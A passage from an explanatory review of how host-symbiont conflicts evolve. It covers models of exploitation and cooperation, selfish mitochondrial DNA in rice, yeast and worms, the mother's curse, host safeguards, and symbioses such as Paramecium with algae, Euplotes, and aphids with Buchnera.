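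The result also depends on the equations multiplying the effects of host genes and symbiont genes on the host's fitness, so that a symbiont does the same proportional harm to a host that feeds it well as to one that feeds it poorly. If a symbiont did less harm to hosts that fed it well, selection could favour those hosts. The model does not include this possibility, so it cannot rule it out.

### How much depends on the assumptions

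Lynch and colleagues assume that each further step towards cooperation has the same proportional effect on the host and the same cost to the symbiont. But the benefit to the host may level off. A host short of an amino acid gains a lot from the first small supply and little from a surplus. Suppose there are 5,000 hosts with 1,000 symbionts each, no transfer, and a cost to the symbiont (β) of 0.001. Selection then favours another step only while the benefit to the host (α) is above 0.0002. If α started at 0.001 and fell as the supply grew, the symbiont would probably become partly cooperative and stop there. The sharp switch between serving and exploiting could therefore be partly a result of the assumption that each step has the same effect.

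The model also applies only to traits that help one partner at the other's expense. Waste is different because keeping it can harm a cell, as Boza's model of syntrophy illustrated. For a trait such as releasing waste, β would be zero or negative and there would be no conflict to resolve. If mitochondria began with an exchange of waste, the exchange could have benefited both partners while their interests still conflicted over how fast the bacterium divided.

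In the model, the environment never changes and the partners depend on each other from the start. Lynch and colleagues accept that a partnership can become established because it lets both species live where neither could live alone, as with many sap-feeding insects. Such a pair might do very well even if the symbiont exploits its host.

The most important assumption for organelles is that m, the rate of transfer between hosts, stays fixed. Transfer encourages harmful symbionts, so hosts might be expected to evolve ways of preventing it, and the inheritance of mitochondria from only one parent has a similar effect. Gene loss could also reduce m, because a bacterium that dies as soon as it leaves a cell cannot easily reach another host. Dependence could then promote cooperation indirectly, by reducing transfer. But a mutation that blocks transfer may bring its benefit only many generations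 later, and Lynch and colleagues leave open whether selection for this delayed benefit is strong enough for the mutation to spread.

The formula also assumes that mutations spread or disappear one at a time, which probably makes the model too favourable to the host. When several mutations spread at once, they interfere with each other, and simulations showed that this can greatly increase the number of hosts needed for cooperation.

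### Hosts that reward and punish

A host can completely change the outcome by treating each symbiont according to what it does. *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations* (Frean and Abraham, 2003) models this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both sides do better if both help, but each does better still by withholding its own help.

Suppose that giving full help costs the giver c and is worth b to the receiver. The host gives a symbiont an amount H₁ if it helps fully and H₀ if it does not help at all, where 1 is the most the host can give. Helping pays for the symbiont only if

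H₁ − H₀ > c/b

The host does best by giving nothing to symbionts that do not help and just over c/b of the maximum to those that help fully. If c is 1 and b is 4, that is slightly more than a quarter. The host then gains about 3.75 and the symbiont barely more than zero, whereas each would gain 3 if both helped fully. Frean and Abraham call this kind of host a miser.

They then simulated 100 hosts with 25 symbionts each. Every new host started with random symbionts, so all transmission was horizontal. The symbionts evolved much faster than the hosts because they went through 25 generations each time a single host was replaced. After about 20 host generations, most of the symbionts cooperated almost fully, and on average they received less than a tenth of what the hosts did.

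These results seem to contradict those of Lynch and colleagues, who found that horizontal transfer and rapid symbiont evolution both favour exploitation of the host. The results differ because, in Frean and Abraham's model, hosts affect which symbionts win the competition inside them. A selfish symbiont loses its advantage if the host withholds resources from it, which is like making β negative. Rapid evolution then works against the symbionts, because they adapt to the host before it has to adapt to them.

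For this to work, the host has to respond to individual symbionts. When hosts responded only to the average level of help, a symbiont that gave nothing received as much as its neighbours, so selection within the host favoured giving less and both sides soon stopped cooperating. But a real host might not need to identify each cheat. Frean and Abraham suggest that it could release a substance that poisons only the symbionts that fail to carry out a useful reaction. Cells do something somewhat similar when they destroy mitochondria that have lost their voltage, since this depends on how each mitochondrion is working.

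Dependence matters more in Frean and Abraham's model than in that of Lynch and colleagues. Its symbionts cannot leave, and Frean and Abraham acknowledge that hosts would probably have to give symbionts more in return if leaving were possible. They suggest that selection may even favour hosts that make leaving difficult. When a symbiont cannot leave, its host can therefore exploit it while giving little in return, but only if the host already has some way to reward helpers or punish cheats.

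The same reasoning suggests how a symbiont might enslave its host. The partner that evolves slowly and makes its help conditional has the advantage, and in the basic mathematics either partner could fill that role. Symbionts usually have shorter generations than their hosts and so tend to evolve faster, which makes them more likely to be the ones enslaved.

### When exploitation comes first

In *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis*, Brockhurst, Cameron and Beckerman (2024) think new partnerships are unlikely to begin with mutual benefit, because two unrelated species that have just met rarely have matching interests. They think exploitation is a more plausible start, and focus on hosts that exploit useful symbionts. If a host can keep the symbiont in place, the host's own interest is enough to explain the partnership. The host may then evolve vertical transmission or ways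 of excluding uncooperative symbionts, and dependence follows.

Dependence can develop quickly when a mutation that helps a symbiont inside its host also harms it outside. Researchers who passed the glowing bacterium *Vibrio fischeri* repeatedly through squid found mutations in a single regulatory gene that had this effect. Brockhurst and colleagues argue that vertical transmission and dependence together necessarily align the partners' interests closely. This is reasonable for a host with one symbiont, but Lynch and colleagues' formula shows that it can fail when many symbionts compete inside each host and there are few hosts.

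Two lineages can also merge while one continues to exploit the other. Law and Dieckmann modelled an exploiter and a victim that could each live alone or join in a pair. Either could be the host. At first, the pair almost never reproduced together. The victim evolved defences that reduced its losses, but these defences made it more likely to die when it lived alone. Eventually, its deaths outside the partnership exceeded its births, and selection began to favour victims that reproduced jointly with their exploiters. The table gives the size of each population:

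| Population | Before evolution | After evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Victim without exploiter | 4,500 | 212 |
| Victim with exploiter | 1,154 | 2,531 |
| Exploiter without victim | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Exploiter with victim | 7,001 | 5,482 |

By the end, the victim could barely survive without the exploiter. Even with the exploiter, its population was far smaller than the 4,500 that could originally live alone. Law and Dieckmann compare this with Jeon's amoebae. Before infection, 93 per cent of amoeba clones were viable. After the amoebae had adapted to the bacteria, 82 per cent were viable with the bacteria and only 7 per cent without.

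This result requires that the victim's defences reduce its fitness even when it lives alone. If it could switch them on only when it met an exploiter, it would keep its ability to live independently. Each pair in the model has just one member of each species, so the exploitation does not come from competition among symbionts inside a host. Exploitation can therefore persist under joint reproduction even without within-host selection.

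A host can also start a lasting association without exploiting its partner. In *Host-initiated microbial association leads to stable ectosymbiosis in an ecological model*, Krishnan, Zachar and colleagues (2026) modelled a host whose own waste slows its growth and a symbiont that feeds on that waste. A mutant host binds symbionts to its surface, where they reduce its exposure to the waste but block some of its food. The mutant spreads if the benefit of less waste outweighs the loss of food. Under stricter conditions, only attached pairs survive. The symbionts stay outside the cell, so this is at most a first step towards endosymbiosis.

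In *The Evolution of Dependence and Cohesion in Incipient Endosymbioses*, Athreya, Czuppon and Gokhale (2025) modelled what might happen next if both dependence and joint reproduction could evolve. The symbiont usually became fully dependent first, because it evolved faster. In the basic version, selection then stopped favouring greater dependence in the host, which kept some ability to live alone. In another version, where partners inside a pair could also produce free-living offspring, the host became completely independent again. Neither partner became dependent at all unless the environment could support enough pairs.

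In the early stages of the model, dependence also evolved faster than joint reproduction. If real partnerships follow that order, many go through a period when the symbiont needs a host but can still switch hosts. Exploitation is most likely to evolve during this period, unless hosts can already punish selfish symbionts.

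## Do organelles still act against the host's interests?

Mitochondria need their host and long ago lost the ability to switch to another. Yet some mutations in mitochondrial DNA spread even though they harm the host. Biologists call such DNA "selfish", a term that describes only how it spreads, since mitochondria have no aims.

### Genes that disable pollen

Most flowering plants pass on their nuclear genes through both seeds and pollen, but their mitochondria usually pass only through seeds. Suppose an average plant bears 100 seeds and its pollen fathers another 100. Each seed gets half its nuclear genes from each parent, so a given copy of a nuclear gene ends up in about 50 of the seeds the plant bears and 50 of those it fathers. If a mitochondrial mutation stops the plant from making pollen, and the resources this saves produce ten more seeds, the mutation gets into 110 seeds instead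 of 100. It therefore spreads, even though the copy of the nuclear gene now gets into only 55 seeds instead of 100.

This condition, cytoplasmic male sterility, has been seen in more than 150 plant species, according to *Histological characterization of anther structure in Tetep-cytoplasmic male sterility*. The mitochondrial genes responsible often contain pieces of ordinary genes joined to sequences of unknown origin. These genes differ between species, which suggests that the condition evolved separately many times, according to *How did a duplicated gene copy evolve into a restorer-of-fertility gene*.

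A mitochondrial gene called *WA352* causes one type of male sterility in rice. *Genome-Wide Association Studies Reveal the Genetic Basis of Fertility Restoration* describes the gene as a recent arrival in wild rice. Its protein binds to COX11, a nuclear-encoded protein that helps break down hydrogen peroxide. According to *Workable male sterility systems for hybrid rice*, damaging oxygen compounds then build up in the tapetum, the layer of cells around the developing pollen. This probably makes the mitochondria leak cytochrome c, a respiratory protein that can set off cell death. The tapetum dies too early and the pollen fails. The gene is active throughout the plant, but researchers found its protein in the anthers, where pollen forms, and not in the leaves, which may be why the rest of the plant stays healthy.

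Rice also has a nuclear gene, *Rf4*, that restores fertility. Its protein enters the mitochondria and reduces the amount of RNA copied from *WA352*, so the host suppresses a mitochondrial gene with an imported protein. Biologists disagree about whether such restorer genes evolve in response to male sterility or exist beforehand. Wang, Zhao and colleagues find evidence for both in *Chicken or egg?* (2026). Restorer-like genes change unusually fast, especially in the parts of their proteins that bind RNA, as expected if they evolve to counter new sterility genes. But variants of *Rf4* occur in ancient wild rice species and seem to be older than *WA352*, so the gene probably had another function first. These findings are compatible because a host that already sends RNA-binding proteins into its mitochondria can evolve restorers from them.

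The conflict can go on indefinitely. When male-sterile plants are rare, there is plenty of pollen to fertilise them. As they become common, each plant that still makes pollen fathers more seeds, so restorer genes spread. *Cytonuclear Genetic Incompatibilities in Plant Speciation* notes that a sterility gene and its restorer can both spread to every plant in a population. All the plants then look normal, and the sterility reappears only when they cross with plants that lack the restorer. Restorers may also harm the plant, since Wang and colleagues warn that restorer proteins could bind to the wrong mitochondrial RNA.

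Rice breeders rely on this conflict. A male-sterile plant can't fertilise itself, so if breeders grow it beside another variety, all of its seeds are hybrids. The other variety supplies the restorer gene, so the hybrid crop can make pollen and therefore grain.

### Faulty DNA that outcompetes working DNA

Baker's yeast can live without respiration, so it survives mitochondrial mutations that would kill most other organisms. According to *A positive role for yeast extrachromosomal rDNA circles?*, about 1 per cent of yeast cells become "petites", which have lost some or all of their mitochondrial DNA and form small colonies. When two yeast cells mate, both contribute mitochondria, so faulty DNA from a petite can compete with working DNA from its partner.

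Kashko, Muravyov and colleagues (2025), in *Inheritance bias of deletion-harbouring mtDNA in yeast*, crossed 22 petite strains with normal yeast. Depending on the strain, 19 to 90 per cent of the offspring could not respire. For an extreme strain from earlier work, the figure was 99 per cent. Petites had more copies of mitochondrial DNA per cell than normal yeast, so their DNA started in the majority. The team's simulations suggested that this did not fully explain the results and that the faulty DNA's share also increased inside the cell after mating.

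The usual explanation for such a gain is faster copying. The most extreme petites have mitochondrial DNA made up of one short stretch, repeated many times, that probably contains a starting point for copying. But Corbi and Amon (2021), in *Decreasing mitochondrial RNA polymerase activity reverses biased inheritance of hypersuppressive mtDNA*, found signs that the faulty DNA also causes the destruction of normal DNA. Of 12 colonies that could not respire after a cross, five had lost every region of normal DNA that the team looked for, four still had them all, and three had lost some regions but kept others. If the normal DNA had only been copied too slowly, whole molecules should have disappeared. This evidence comes from just three colonies and one type of faulty DNA.

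Corbi and Amon also found that the nucleus can influence the outcome. Extra copies of the nuclear gene *PET127* raised the share of offspring with working mitochondria from about 2 per cent to 43 per cent, but had little or no effect against most of the other extreme petites they tested.

Petites are rare in the wild because they grow poorly when oxygen is available. This is an example of the two-level selection described in the previous section, since the faulty DNA spreads within cells but healthy cells outcompete those that carry it. Kashko and colleagues cite an experiment in which a harmful mitochondrial variant took over small yeast populations but not larger ones, as the theory predicts.

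The best-studied case in an animal is *uaDf5*, a mutant mitochondrial DNA in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. It lacks about 3,100 DNA letters, including all or part of four protein-coding genes, so it cannot support respiration by itself and persists only alongside normal copies. In *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection*, Gitschlag, Tate and Patel (2020) found that it stayed at about 60 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA in worms kept apart from normal ones. Embryos had a lower share than their mothers, but their share rose as they grew and ended up slightly higher than their mothers' on average. It rose less when the mother had a high share, which helps to keep the level stable.

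Cells normally regulate how much mitochondrial DNA they contain, but copies of *uaDf5* add to the usual number of normal copies rather than replacing them. If *uaDf5* made up 60 per cent of the total, a cell with 100 normal copies would have another 150 faulty ones. The normal copies probably make the mutant less harmful and so easier for the worm to tolerate. The worm's response to mitochondrial stress helps *uaDf5* to multiply, although *Regulation of defective mitochondrial DNA accumulation and transmission in C. elegans* reports that *uaDf5* still persists, at lower levels, in worms without that response.

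Worms with *uaDf5* respire less, develop more slowly and have fewer offspring. *A persistent mitochondrial deletion reduces fitness and sperm performance in heteroplasmic populations* reports that their sperm also swim more slowly. To measure the overall effect on fitness, Gitschlag and colleagues kept carriers and normal worms on the same plates for ten generations. The share of carriers fell in all eight mixed populations. In the eight populations made up only of carriers, *uaDf5* stayed near 60 per cent of mitochondrial DNA.

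Such mutants also occur in the wild. Clark, Howe and colleagues (2012) report in *Selfish Little Circles* that a harmful deletion is widespread in a related worm, *C. briggsae*. Competition among hosts is the main limit on these mutants. *Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes an experiment in which researchers removed nearly all of that competition by breeding each generation from a single worm. Under these conditions, another deletion stayed above 80 per cent for more than 250 generations.

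It is hard to tell how common selfish mitochondrial DNA is. *A battle for transmission* points out that biologists notice it only when it also harms its host, and that a very harmful mutant can disappear by driving its host extinct.

### Mutations that harm only males

A mitochondrial mutation can also persist without providing any advantage. In most animals, sons get their mother's mitochondria but pass none to their own children. Selection can therefore hardly remove a mutation that kills males or makes them infertile but does not affect females. Biologists call this the mother's curse.

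The best evidence in people comes from Leber's hereditary optic neuropathy, a disease that destroys cells of the optic nerve and often causes permanent blindness. *Leber's Hereditary Optic Neuropathy-Gene Therapy* (Koilkonda and Guy, 2010) reports that about half of the men with a mutation for the disease develop it, but only 10 per cent of the women. One of these mutations reached Quebec in 1669 with a woman the French crown had sent to marry a settler. *Investigating the Impact of a Curse* (Kyrgiafini, Giannoulis and colleagues, 2022) reports that she had ten children, six of them daughters.

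Quebec has unusually complete family records, and mitochondrial DNA follows the female line, so researchers can work out who inherited the mutation without testing them. They identified 2,038 carriers, according to Emmanuel Milot's account of the project, *The mother's curse, from flies to humans*. In *Mother's curse neutralizes natural selection against a human genetic disease*, Milot and colleagues (2017) followed the mutation over 290 years. Male carriers left far fewer descendants than other men or female carriers did, mostly because many died as infants. If fathers had passed on mitochondria instead of mothers, the mutation's frequency would have fallen by 35.5 per cent each generation, to about 1 per cent of its original level after ten generations. Under maternal inheritance, the team predicted a slight, statistically insignificant increase. About one person in 2,000 in Quebec has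 the mutation today.

This is strong evidence because it measures survival and reproduction directly, whereas a disease that strikes late in life may have little effect on either. But the infant deaths are puzzling, because the disease usually appears in adulthood, and Milot acknowledges that doctors had not linked the mutation to infant mortality. All the carriers in the female line inherited the founder's whole mitochondrial genome, so a different mutation in it could be partly responsible. That would still be a case of the mother's curse, but not one caused by this mutation alone.

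It is much less clear that such effects are common. *Mother's Curse effects on lifespan and aging* (Edmands, 2024) describes the evidence as patchy, with conflicting results even for the same trait in the same species. The strongest support comes from fruit flies. *Mother's curse is pervasive across a large mitonuclear Drosophila panel* reports that, when nine types of mitochondrial DNA were combined with nine nuclear backgrounds, the mitochondrial type affected wing size more in males than in females. But a study of 108 mammal species found no sex difference in how mitochondrial mutations affected lifespan or ageing. In nearly all the species with supporting evidence, males and females also have different sex chromosomes, which can produce similar patterns.

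Some cases may be hidden because, when a mutation harms males, selection favours nuclear genes that counteract it, just as it favours restorer genes in plants. The harm then appears only when a cross separates the mutation from the counteracting genes, which may be why so much of the evidence comes from species that are easy to cross in a laboratory.

### What keeps the conflict in check

Uniparental inheritance, in which offspring get mitochondria from only one parent, keeps a selfish mutant in the family line where it arose. If both parents contributed, the mutant could enter healthy lines at every mating, as petite DNA does in yeast. Male fruit flies help prevent this by removing mitochondrial DNA from their sperm, and the fertilised egg destroys paternal mitochondria that still get in. *Poldip2 promotes mtDNA elimination during Drosophila spermatogenesis to ensure maternal inheritance*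 reports 47 mutant lines of flies whose sperm kept much of this DNA. The team traced one of them to a nuclear gene, *poldip2*. Fathers without a working copy of the gene passed mitochondrial DNA to their offspring.

The barrier sometimes lets the father's mitochondria through. Edmands gives estimates of this leakage that range from one offspring in a million in mice to 6 per cent in some fruit flies and plants. Leakage can be much higher in crosses between species. Parakatselaki, Zapri and colleagues (2026), in *Paternal leakage of mitochondrial DNA is genetically controlled in Drosophila*, crossed two species of fruit fly and found the father's mitochondrial DNA in 50 per cent of sons but only 1.3 per cent of daughters. Leakage into sons matters less, because sons rarely pass mitochondria on.

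Uniparental inheritance also creates conflicts of its own. A mitochondrial gene benefits from disabling pollen only because pollen does not carry mitochondria to the next generation, and the mother's curse exists only because fathers do not pass on their mitochondria. Uniparental inheritance does not stop a selfish mutant such as *uaDf5* from spreading within one maternal line, either.

Mammals have a further safeguard, which biologists call the bottleneck. In the cells that become eggs, the number of copies of mitochondrial DNA falls sharply before rising again. Suppose 10 per cent of a mother's copies are faulty. If each egg's DNA descended from 100 randomly chosen copies, most eggs would have between 4 and 16 per cent faulty copies. If it descended from only 10, about 35 per cent of eggs would have no faulty copies, while about 7 per cent would have 30 per cent or more. Selection can then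 remove many faulty copies at once if the worst-affected eggs or offspring die.

Kremer, Golder and colleagues (2025), in *The bottleneck for maternal transmission of mtDNA is linked to purifying selection*, tested this in mice. They started with females that made many errors when copying mitochondrial DNA, then bred out the gene responsible so that the family would inherit the mutations without adding new ones at the same rate. They also altered nuclear genes that affect the number of copies or the destruction of mitochondria, and counted the mutations in 161 descendants:

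| Change to the mice | Median number of mitochondrial mutations per mouse |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5 |
| Less TFAM, so fewer copies and a tighter bottleneck | 29 |
| More TFAM, so more copies | 58 |
| No ULK2, so less general recycling of cell parts | 74 |
| No BCL2L13, so less targeted removal of mitochondria | 39 |

Kremer and colleagues conclude that a tighter bottleneck and normal recycling both strengthen selection against harmful mutations. The mutation counts fit this, but a tight bottleneck also removes rare mutations by chance, harmful or not. A better test is whether mutations that change a protein become rarer relative to those that don't. The ratio of the two moved in the expected direction in the mice with less TFAM and in those without ULK2, but neither median differed significantly from that of ordinary mice. The experiment shows that hosts can limit the number of mutations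 they pass on, but it is weaker evidence that they selectively remove harmful ones.

Worms provide more direct evidence that destroying mitochondria protects offspring. They remove many mitochondria as an egg becomes an embryo. *Programmed mitophagy at the oocyte-to-zygote transition promotes species immortality* reports that about 25 per cent of embryos died when their mothers lacked a gene needed for this removal. When researchers also damaged the mothers' mitochondrial DNA with ultraviolet light, about 50 per cent died. The same dose caused no extra deaths in normal worms.

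This safeguard can still miss faulty DNA. A cell that uses voltage to select which mitochondria to destroy will spare one with enough normal DNA to keep working. *uaDf5* persists in worms that can destroy mitochondria, and mutations escape removal in people too. Kremer and colleagues report that at least one in 250 healthy people has a disease-causing mutation in more than 10 per cent of their mitochondrial DNA.

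When the other safeguards fail, nuclear genes can evolve to cancel the harm, as *Rf4* does in rice. This can work very well against a particular mutation, but only after a suitable nuclear variant arises and spreads. Edmands notes that biologists still debate how often this happens quickly enough. The mitochondrial gene also remains in place and can cause harm again if a cross removes the nuclear one.

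### Mitochondria and cell death

Animal cells can kill themselves through apoptosis, an orderly process that removes damaged, infected or unneeded cells. In mammals, mitochondria often trigger it. Two proteins, BAX and BAK, open holes in the mitochondrion's outer membrane and release cytochrome c, the same protein that probably leaks in male-sterile rice. In the surrounding fluid, cytochrome c helps activate caspases, enzymes that break down the cell. Other proteins, including BCL-2, inhibit BAX and BAK.

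Mitochondria contain the trigger for their host cell's death, and some biologists have proposed that this mechanism began as a weapon. A bacterium that could still leave its host might have benefited from killing a failing cell, feeding on the remains and moving on. James (2025), in *Relationship troubles at the mitochondrial level*, considers it feasible that early mitochondria were parasites that sometimes killed their hosts. Some bacteria have proteins related to caspases, and BAX is similar in shape to parts of certain bacterial toxins, which supports the weapon hypothesis.

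Others think the host built the mechanism from parts that already had other uses. Cytochrome c normally carries electrons in respiration, so its appearance outside the mitochondrion is a reliable sign of serious damage. A single-celled host would rarely benefit from dying in response, but an animal can benefit from losing a damaged cell. The protein family that includes BAX and BCL-2 is known mainly from animals, which appeared long after mitochondria had become organelles. This is a strong reason to think that the mammalian trigger is not an ancient weapon in its original form, though some of its parts may have come from one. Bacterial ancestry would not prove that they did, because a protein's original job may have had nothing to do with killing.

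The nucleus now controls apoptosis. It encodes BAX, BAK, BCL-2, the caspases and cytochrome c, and human cells that have lost their mitochondrial DNA can still undergo apoptosis. A failing mitochondrion can trigger its cell's death, but it would die too, so its genes could benefit only if the cell's death helped other copies of them.

Male-sterile rice meets that condition. The mitochondrial gene *WA352* apparently kills host cells by making mitochondria leak cytochrome c. The mitochondria in those cells die as well, but they were in tissue that serves only pollen and could not have passed to the next generation. Identical copies elsewhere in the plant can pass into its seeds.

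## Who gained, and how typical is this outcome?

Selfish mitochondrial DNA still harms its hosts at times, but hosts keep most of it in check. It is tempting to conclude that the host won. Biologists describe the relationship as partnership, domestication, enslavement, captivity or addiction, and each word makes a different claim:

| Word | What it claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership (mutualism) | Both sides leave more descendants together than apart | Growth of each side, together and alone |
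| Domestication | The host controls the symbiont's reproduction and has changed the symbiont to its own advantage | The host's effect on the symbiont's division and survival |
| Enslavement | The symbiont benefits the host at its own expense | The cost to the symbiont as well as the gain to the host |
| Captivity | The symbiont cannot leave | Whether it can live or spread outside the host |
| Addiction | The host cannot live without the symbiont, even if it never gained from it | Removal of the symbiont, and a comparison with hosts that never had it |

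Several of these descriptions can be true of the same host and bacterium. For mitochondria and plastids, the evidence for captivity and host control is very strong. Partnership and enslavement are much harder to establish, because both require knowing how the bacterium would have done on its own.

### The comparison with farm animals

*In the beginning was the word* (Oborník, 2019) compares the origin of plastids with the domestication of animals. People first killed and ate wild animals, then found that some could live close to them and provide things hunting could not, such as milk. Only a few species were suitable, just as only a few bacteria became organelles. Farm animals and people came to depend on each other, and both became far more numerous. Oborník thinks endosymbiosis brings similar advantages to both sides.

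He also points out that this account describes events from the host's point of view. If the ancestor of mitochondria invaded its host as a parasite, the bacterium was the active party, and people could be seen as "very sophisticated motile incubators for bacteria".

The comparison with cattle is useful because it shows that a lineage can become numerous while losing its independence. There are more than a billion cattle today, but their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in the seventeenth century. The comparison understates how dependent organelles have become, however. Cattle that escape from a farm can sometimes live and breed without people, while no mitochondrion can live and reproduce outside a cell. Farmers also choose which animals to breed, whereas host control of organelles evolved without anyone planning it.

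### Mutual benefit is easier to assume than to measure

In 2017 Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon argued that biologists routinely assume endosymbiosis benefits both sides but seldom show it. Other reviews support them. *Experimental Evolution as an Underutilized Tool for Studying Beneficial Animal–Microbe Interactions* notes that many studies show microbes benefiting hosts, but few show hosts benefiting microbes. Garcia and Gerardo (2014), in *The symbiont side of symbiosis*, conclude that nobody knows whether most microbial symbionts benefit. Some receive food from their hosts, but researchers have not always checked whether the food leads to more offspring. Not all symbionts escape competitors and predators by living inside a host.

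Part of the reason is practical. A researcher can often remove a symbiont with antibiotics and see how the host does without it. The reverse experiment requires growing the symbiont alone, and many symbionts have lost the genes for that.

Richards and Moran (2024), in *Symbiosis*, list what can happen to a symbiont even in a long-established partnership, including entrapment, gene loss, expulsion and digestion. The host may end up relying on a fragile partner full of harmful mutations. This fits the 2026 model described earlier, in which many partnerships that seemed mutual were stalemates.

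### *Paramecium* and its algae

*Paramecium bursaria* is a single-celled pond organism that eats bacteria and usually houses green algae called *Chlorella*. The algae give it sugar, and it gives them nitrogen. Researchers can separate the two and grow each alone, so this is one of the few pairs in which they can measure what each partner gains and loses.

In *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016) grew *Paramecium* with and without algae at light levels from darkness to fairly bright light. They gave some cultures plenty of bacteria to eat and others about a sixteenth as many. They also extracted algae and grew them alone at the same light levels.

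The algae were a burden to the host in the dark, where populations of *Paramecium* with algae shrank. At intermediate light levels they made no difference. In the brightest light, hosts with algae grew about twice as fast as hosts without them when food was plentiful, and five times as fast when it was scarce.

Free-living algae became more numerous as the light increased, but algae inside hosts were most numerous in dim light and least numerous in the brightest light. Since the free-living algae thrived in bright light, the light itself was not causing the decline inside hosts. The host probably keeps fewer algae in bright light because each one makes more sugar there, and supporting fewer algae uses less nitrogen. Algae inside hosts also used light less efficiently, as they would if they were short of nitrogen, though the researchers did not measure the nitrogen supply directly.

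Lowe and colleagues found that some algae escaped and formed small free-living populations, but only at light levels where the host gained nothing from having them. They found no free-living algae in the brightest light, where hosts gained most from the algae and the algae had most to gain from leaving. They take this as a sign that hosts tighten their control when the algae are most valuable. But hosts also multiplied fastest in bright light and may have eaten any algae that escaped.

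The team found no conditions in which both sides benefited. But the algae grown alone lived in a prepared medium with no predators, and a pond is much more dangerous. Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019) mention in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* that hosts might protect algae from viruses or excessive light. The experiment shows that the algae did worse inside a host than they would alone in safe conditions, but algae outside a host may not normally live in such conditions.

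It is similarly unclear whether the algae in reef-building corals lose out by living there. According to Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, they double every 70 to 100 days, compared with every three days when they live freely, and hand over about 95 per cent of what they make by photosynthesis. But a population's growth depends on deaths as well as divisions, so algae protected inside a coral could leave just as many descendants if predators eat free algae almost as fast as they divide.

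Whether a relationship counts as mutualism can even depend on the comparison chosen. In Law and Dieckmann's model, a victim that puts a lot of resources into defending itself may reproduce faster inside its exploiter than outside. Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues call this mutualism because the victim does better inside than it would living free among exploiters. They also acknowledge that it would have done best never meeting an exploiter. People who disagree about whether a symbiont gained may therefore be comparing it with different alternatives.

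### *Euplotes* and its replaceable bacteria

*Euplotes* is another single-celled predator, and many of its species cannot live without bacteria, most often *Polynucleobacter*. *Cellular interactions and evolutionary origins of endosymbiotic relationships with ciliates* reports that one cell can contain up to 1,000 of these bacteria, and that in these species neither partner can grow without the other. This mutual dependence resembles an early stage in the evolution of an organelle.

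The essential bacteria in the ciliate *Euplotes* do not last long enough to become organelles. In *All essential endosymbionts of the ciliate Euplotes are cyclically replaced*, Boscaro, Syberg-Olsen and colleagues (2022) examined every known essential symbiont of *Euplotes* and found that all were recent arrivals. The hosts have needed bacteria for a very long time, but no line of bacteria has stayed with them throughout.

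Close relatives of these bacteria live freely in fresh water. *Euplotes* takes some in, their genomes deteriorate, and eventually new bacteria take their place. In UBC Science's *Hostage situation or harmony?* (2017), Vittorio Boscaro says the bacterium gains no advantage from the relationship. Keeling, who also worked on the study, compares its position to death row, where a prisoner is safe and well fed for a while.

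The evidence for this is less direct than for *Paramecium*. Nobody can grow the captured bacteria alone to see how they would have done, and most lines of free-living bacteria also die out eventually. But captured bacteria that can no longer live outside their host die out once the host replaces them. Their genes do not seem to survive in the host either. *Detection and functional analysis of horizontal gene transfer events* searched four species of *Euplotes* for genes from these essential symbionts and found none.

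*Euplotes* therefore shows an outcome that the argument from dependence does not cover. Its bacteria became dependent on their host without destroying it or being absorbed. The host needs some bacterium to do the job, but it can replace any particular one.

### What would count as a gain for the bacterium?

The ancestor of mitochondria did extremely well by number of descendants. Oborník assumes 100 mitochondria in each of the body's 30 trillion cells, which gives 3,000 trillion per person and about 2 × 10²⁵ in all living people. This estimate is very rough, because most human cells are red blood cells, which have no mitochondria, while a liver cell can have 2,000. Other animals, plants, fungi and single-celled eukaryotes add vastly more.

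Even so, the large number of mitochondria does not show that their ancestor left more descendants by moving into a host. Some free-living alphaproteobacteria are among the most abundant cells in the ocean. If the ancestor had stayed outside, its descendants might be just as numerous today, or they might have died out long ago.

Mitochondria have completely lost the ability to reproduce on their own. This matters in evolution because they cannot survive their host's extinction, whereas a bacterium that can live outside its host might.

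Judged by gene survival, the outcome for the bacterium is mixed. Most of the ancestor's genes have disappeared, but a few hundred probably survive in eukaryotes, mostly in the nucleus. It is debatable whether those still count as the bacterium's, because they now reproduce as part of the host. A gene in the nucleus passes through sperm as well as eggs, so selection no longer favours it for helping mitochondria at the expense of males. It may also have acquired a function elsewhere in the cell.

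### The host is bound too

A host can control its symbiont and still be unable to give it up. Bennett and Moran (2015), in *Heritable symbiosis*, call inherited dependence an evolutionary "rabbit hole" because hosts enter it easily and almost never get out. Their main example is the aphid and its bacterium *Buchnera*, which makes amino acids missing from the aphid's diet of plant sap.

The process begins with a real benefit, but once *Buchnera* is always present, the aphid can accumulate mutations that would harm it only if the bacterium were missing. After 150 million years, aphids that lose *Buchnera* have few or no young, even on a diet that supplies everything the bacterium used to provide.

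The bacterium inside aphids deteriorates as harmful mutations build up in its genome through Muller's ratchet. Selection then favours aphids that can make up for the bacterium's faults. But each fault that the host covers lets the bacterium safely lose another gene, which leaves the host with more to support.

Bennett and Moran describe several disadvantages for the host. Heat that an aphid would survive can kill most of its *Buchnera*, whose proteins have become unstable. To keep those proteins working, *Buchnera* constantly makes a protective chaperone at levels that *E. coli* reaches only in extreme heat. If aphids feed for long enough on plants rich in some nutrient, *Buchnera* can lose the genes for making it, and the aphids can't return to plants with less of it. Aphids have also lost many of the immune genes that other insects use against bacteria. This may have helped them house symbionts,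 but it seems to make them more vulnerable to infection.

Many cicadas rely on two bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Hodgkinia*, which make different amino acids. In 2014 James Van Leuven, McCutcheon and colleagues reported that *Hodgkinia* had split into two lineages inside a single species of cicada. Each had lost genes that the other still had, so the insect needed both to get what one used to supply. Researchers later found that in periodical cicadas, which live for 13 or 17 years, *Hodgkinia* had split into more than a dozen different genomes. The cicada has to pass on enough of them to its eggs, apparently without any new benefit.

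The usual way for a host to cope with a symbiont's decaying genome is to take in another symbiont. Some Japanese cicadas have replaced *Hodgkinia* with a fungus related to species that kill cicadas. One aphid, *Cinara cedri*, has kept *Buchnera* but also needs a second bacterium, which makes some of the amino acids that *Buchnera* no longer can. Replacement only postpones the problem, because the new symbiont's genome starts to decay as well.

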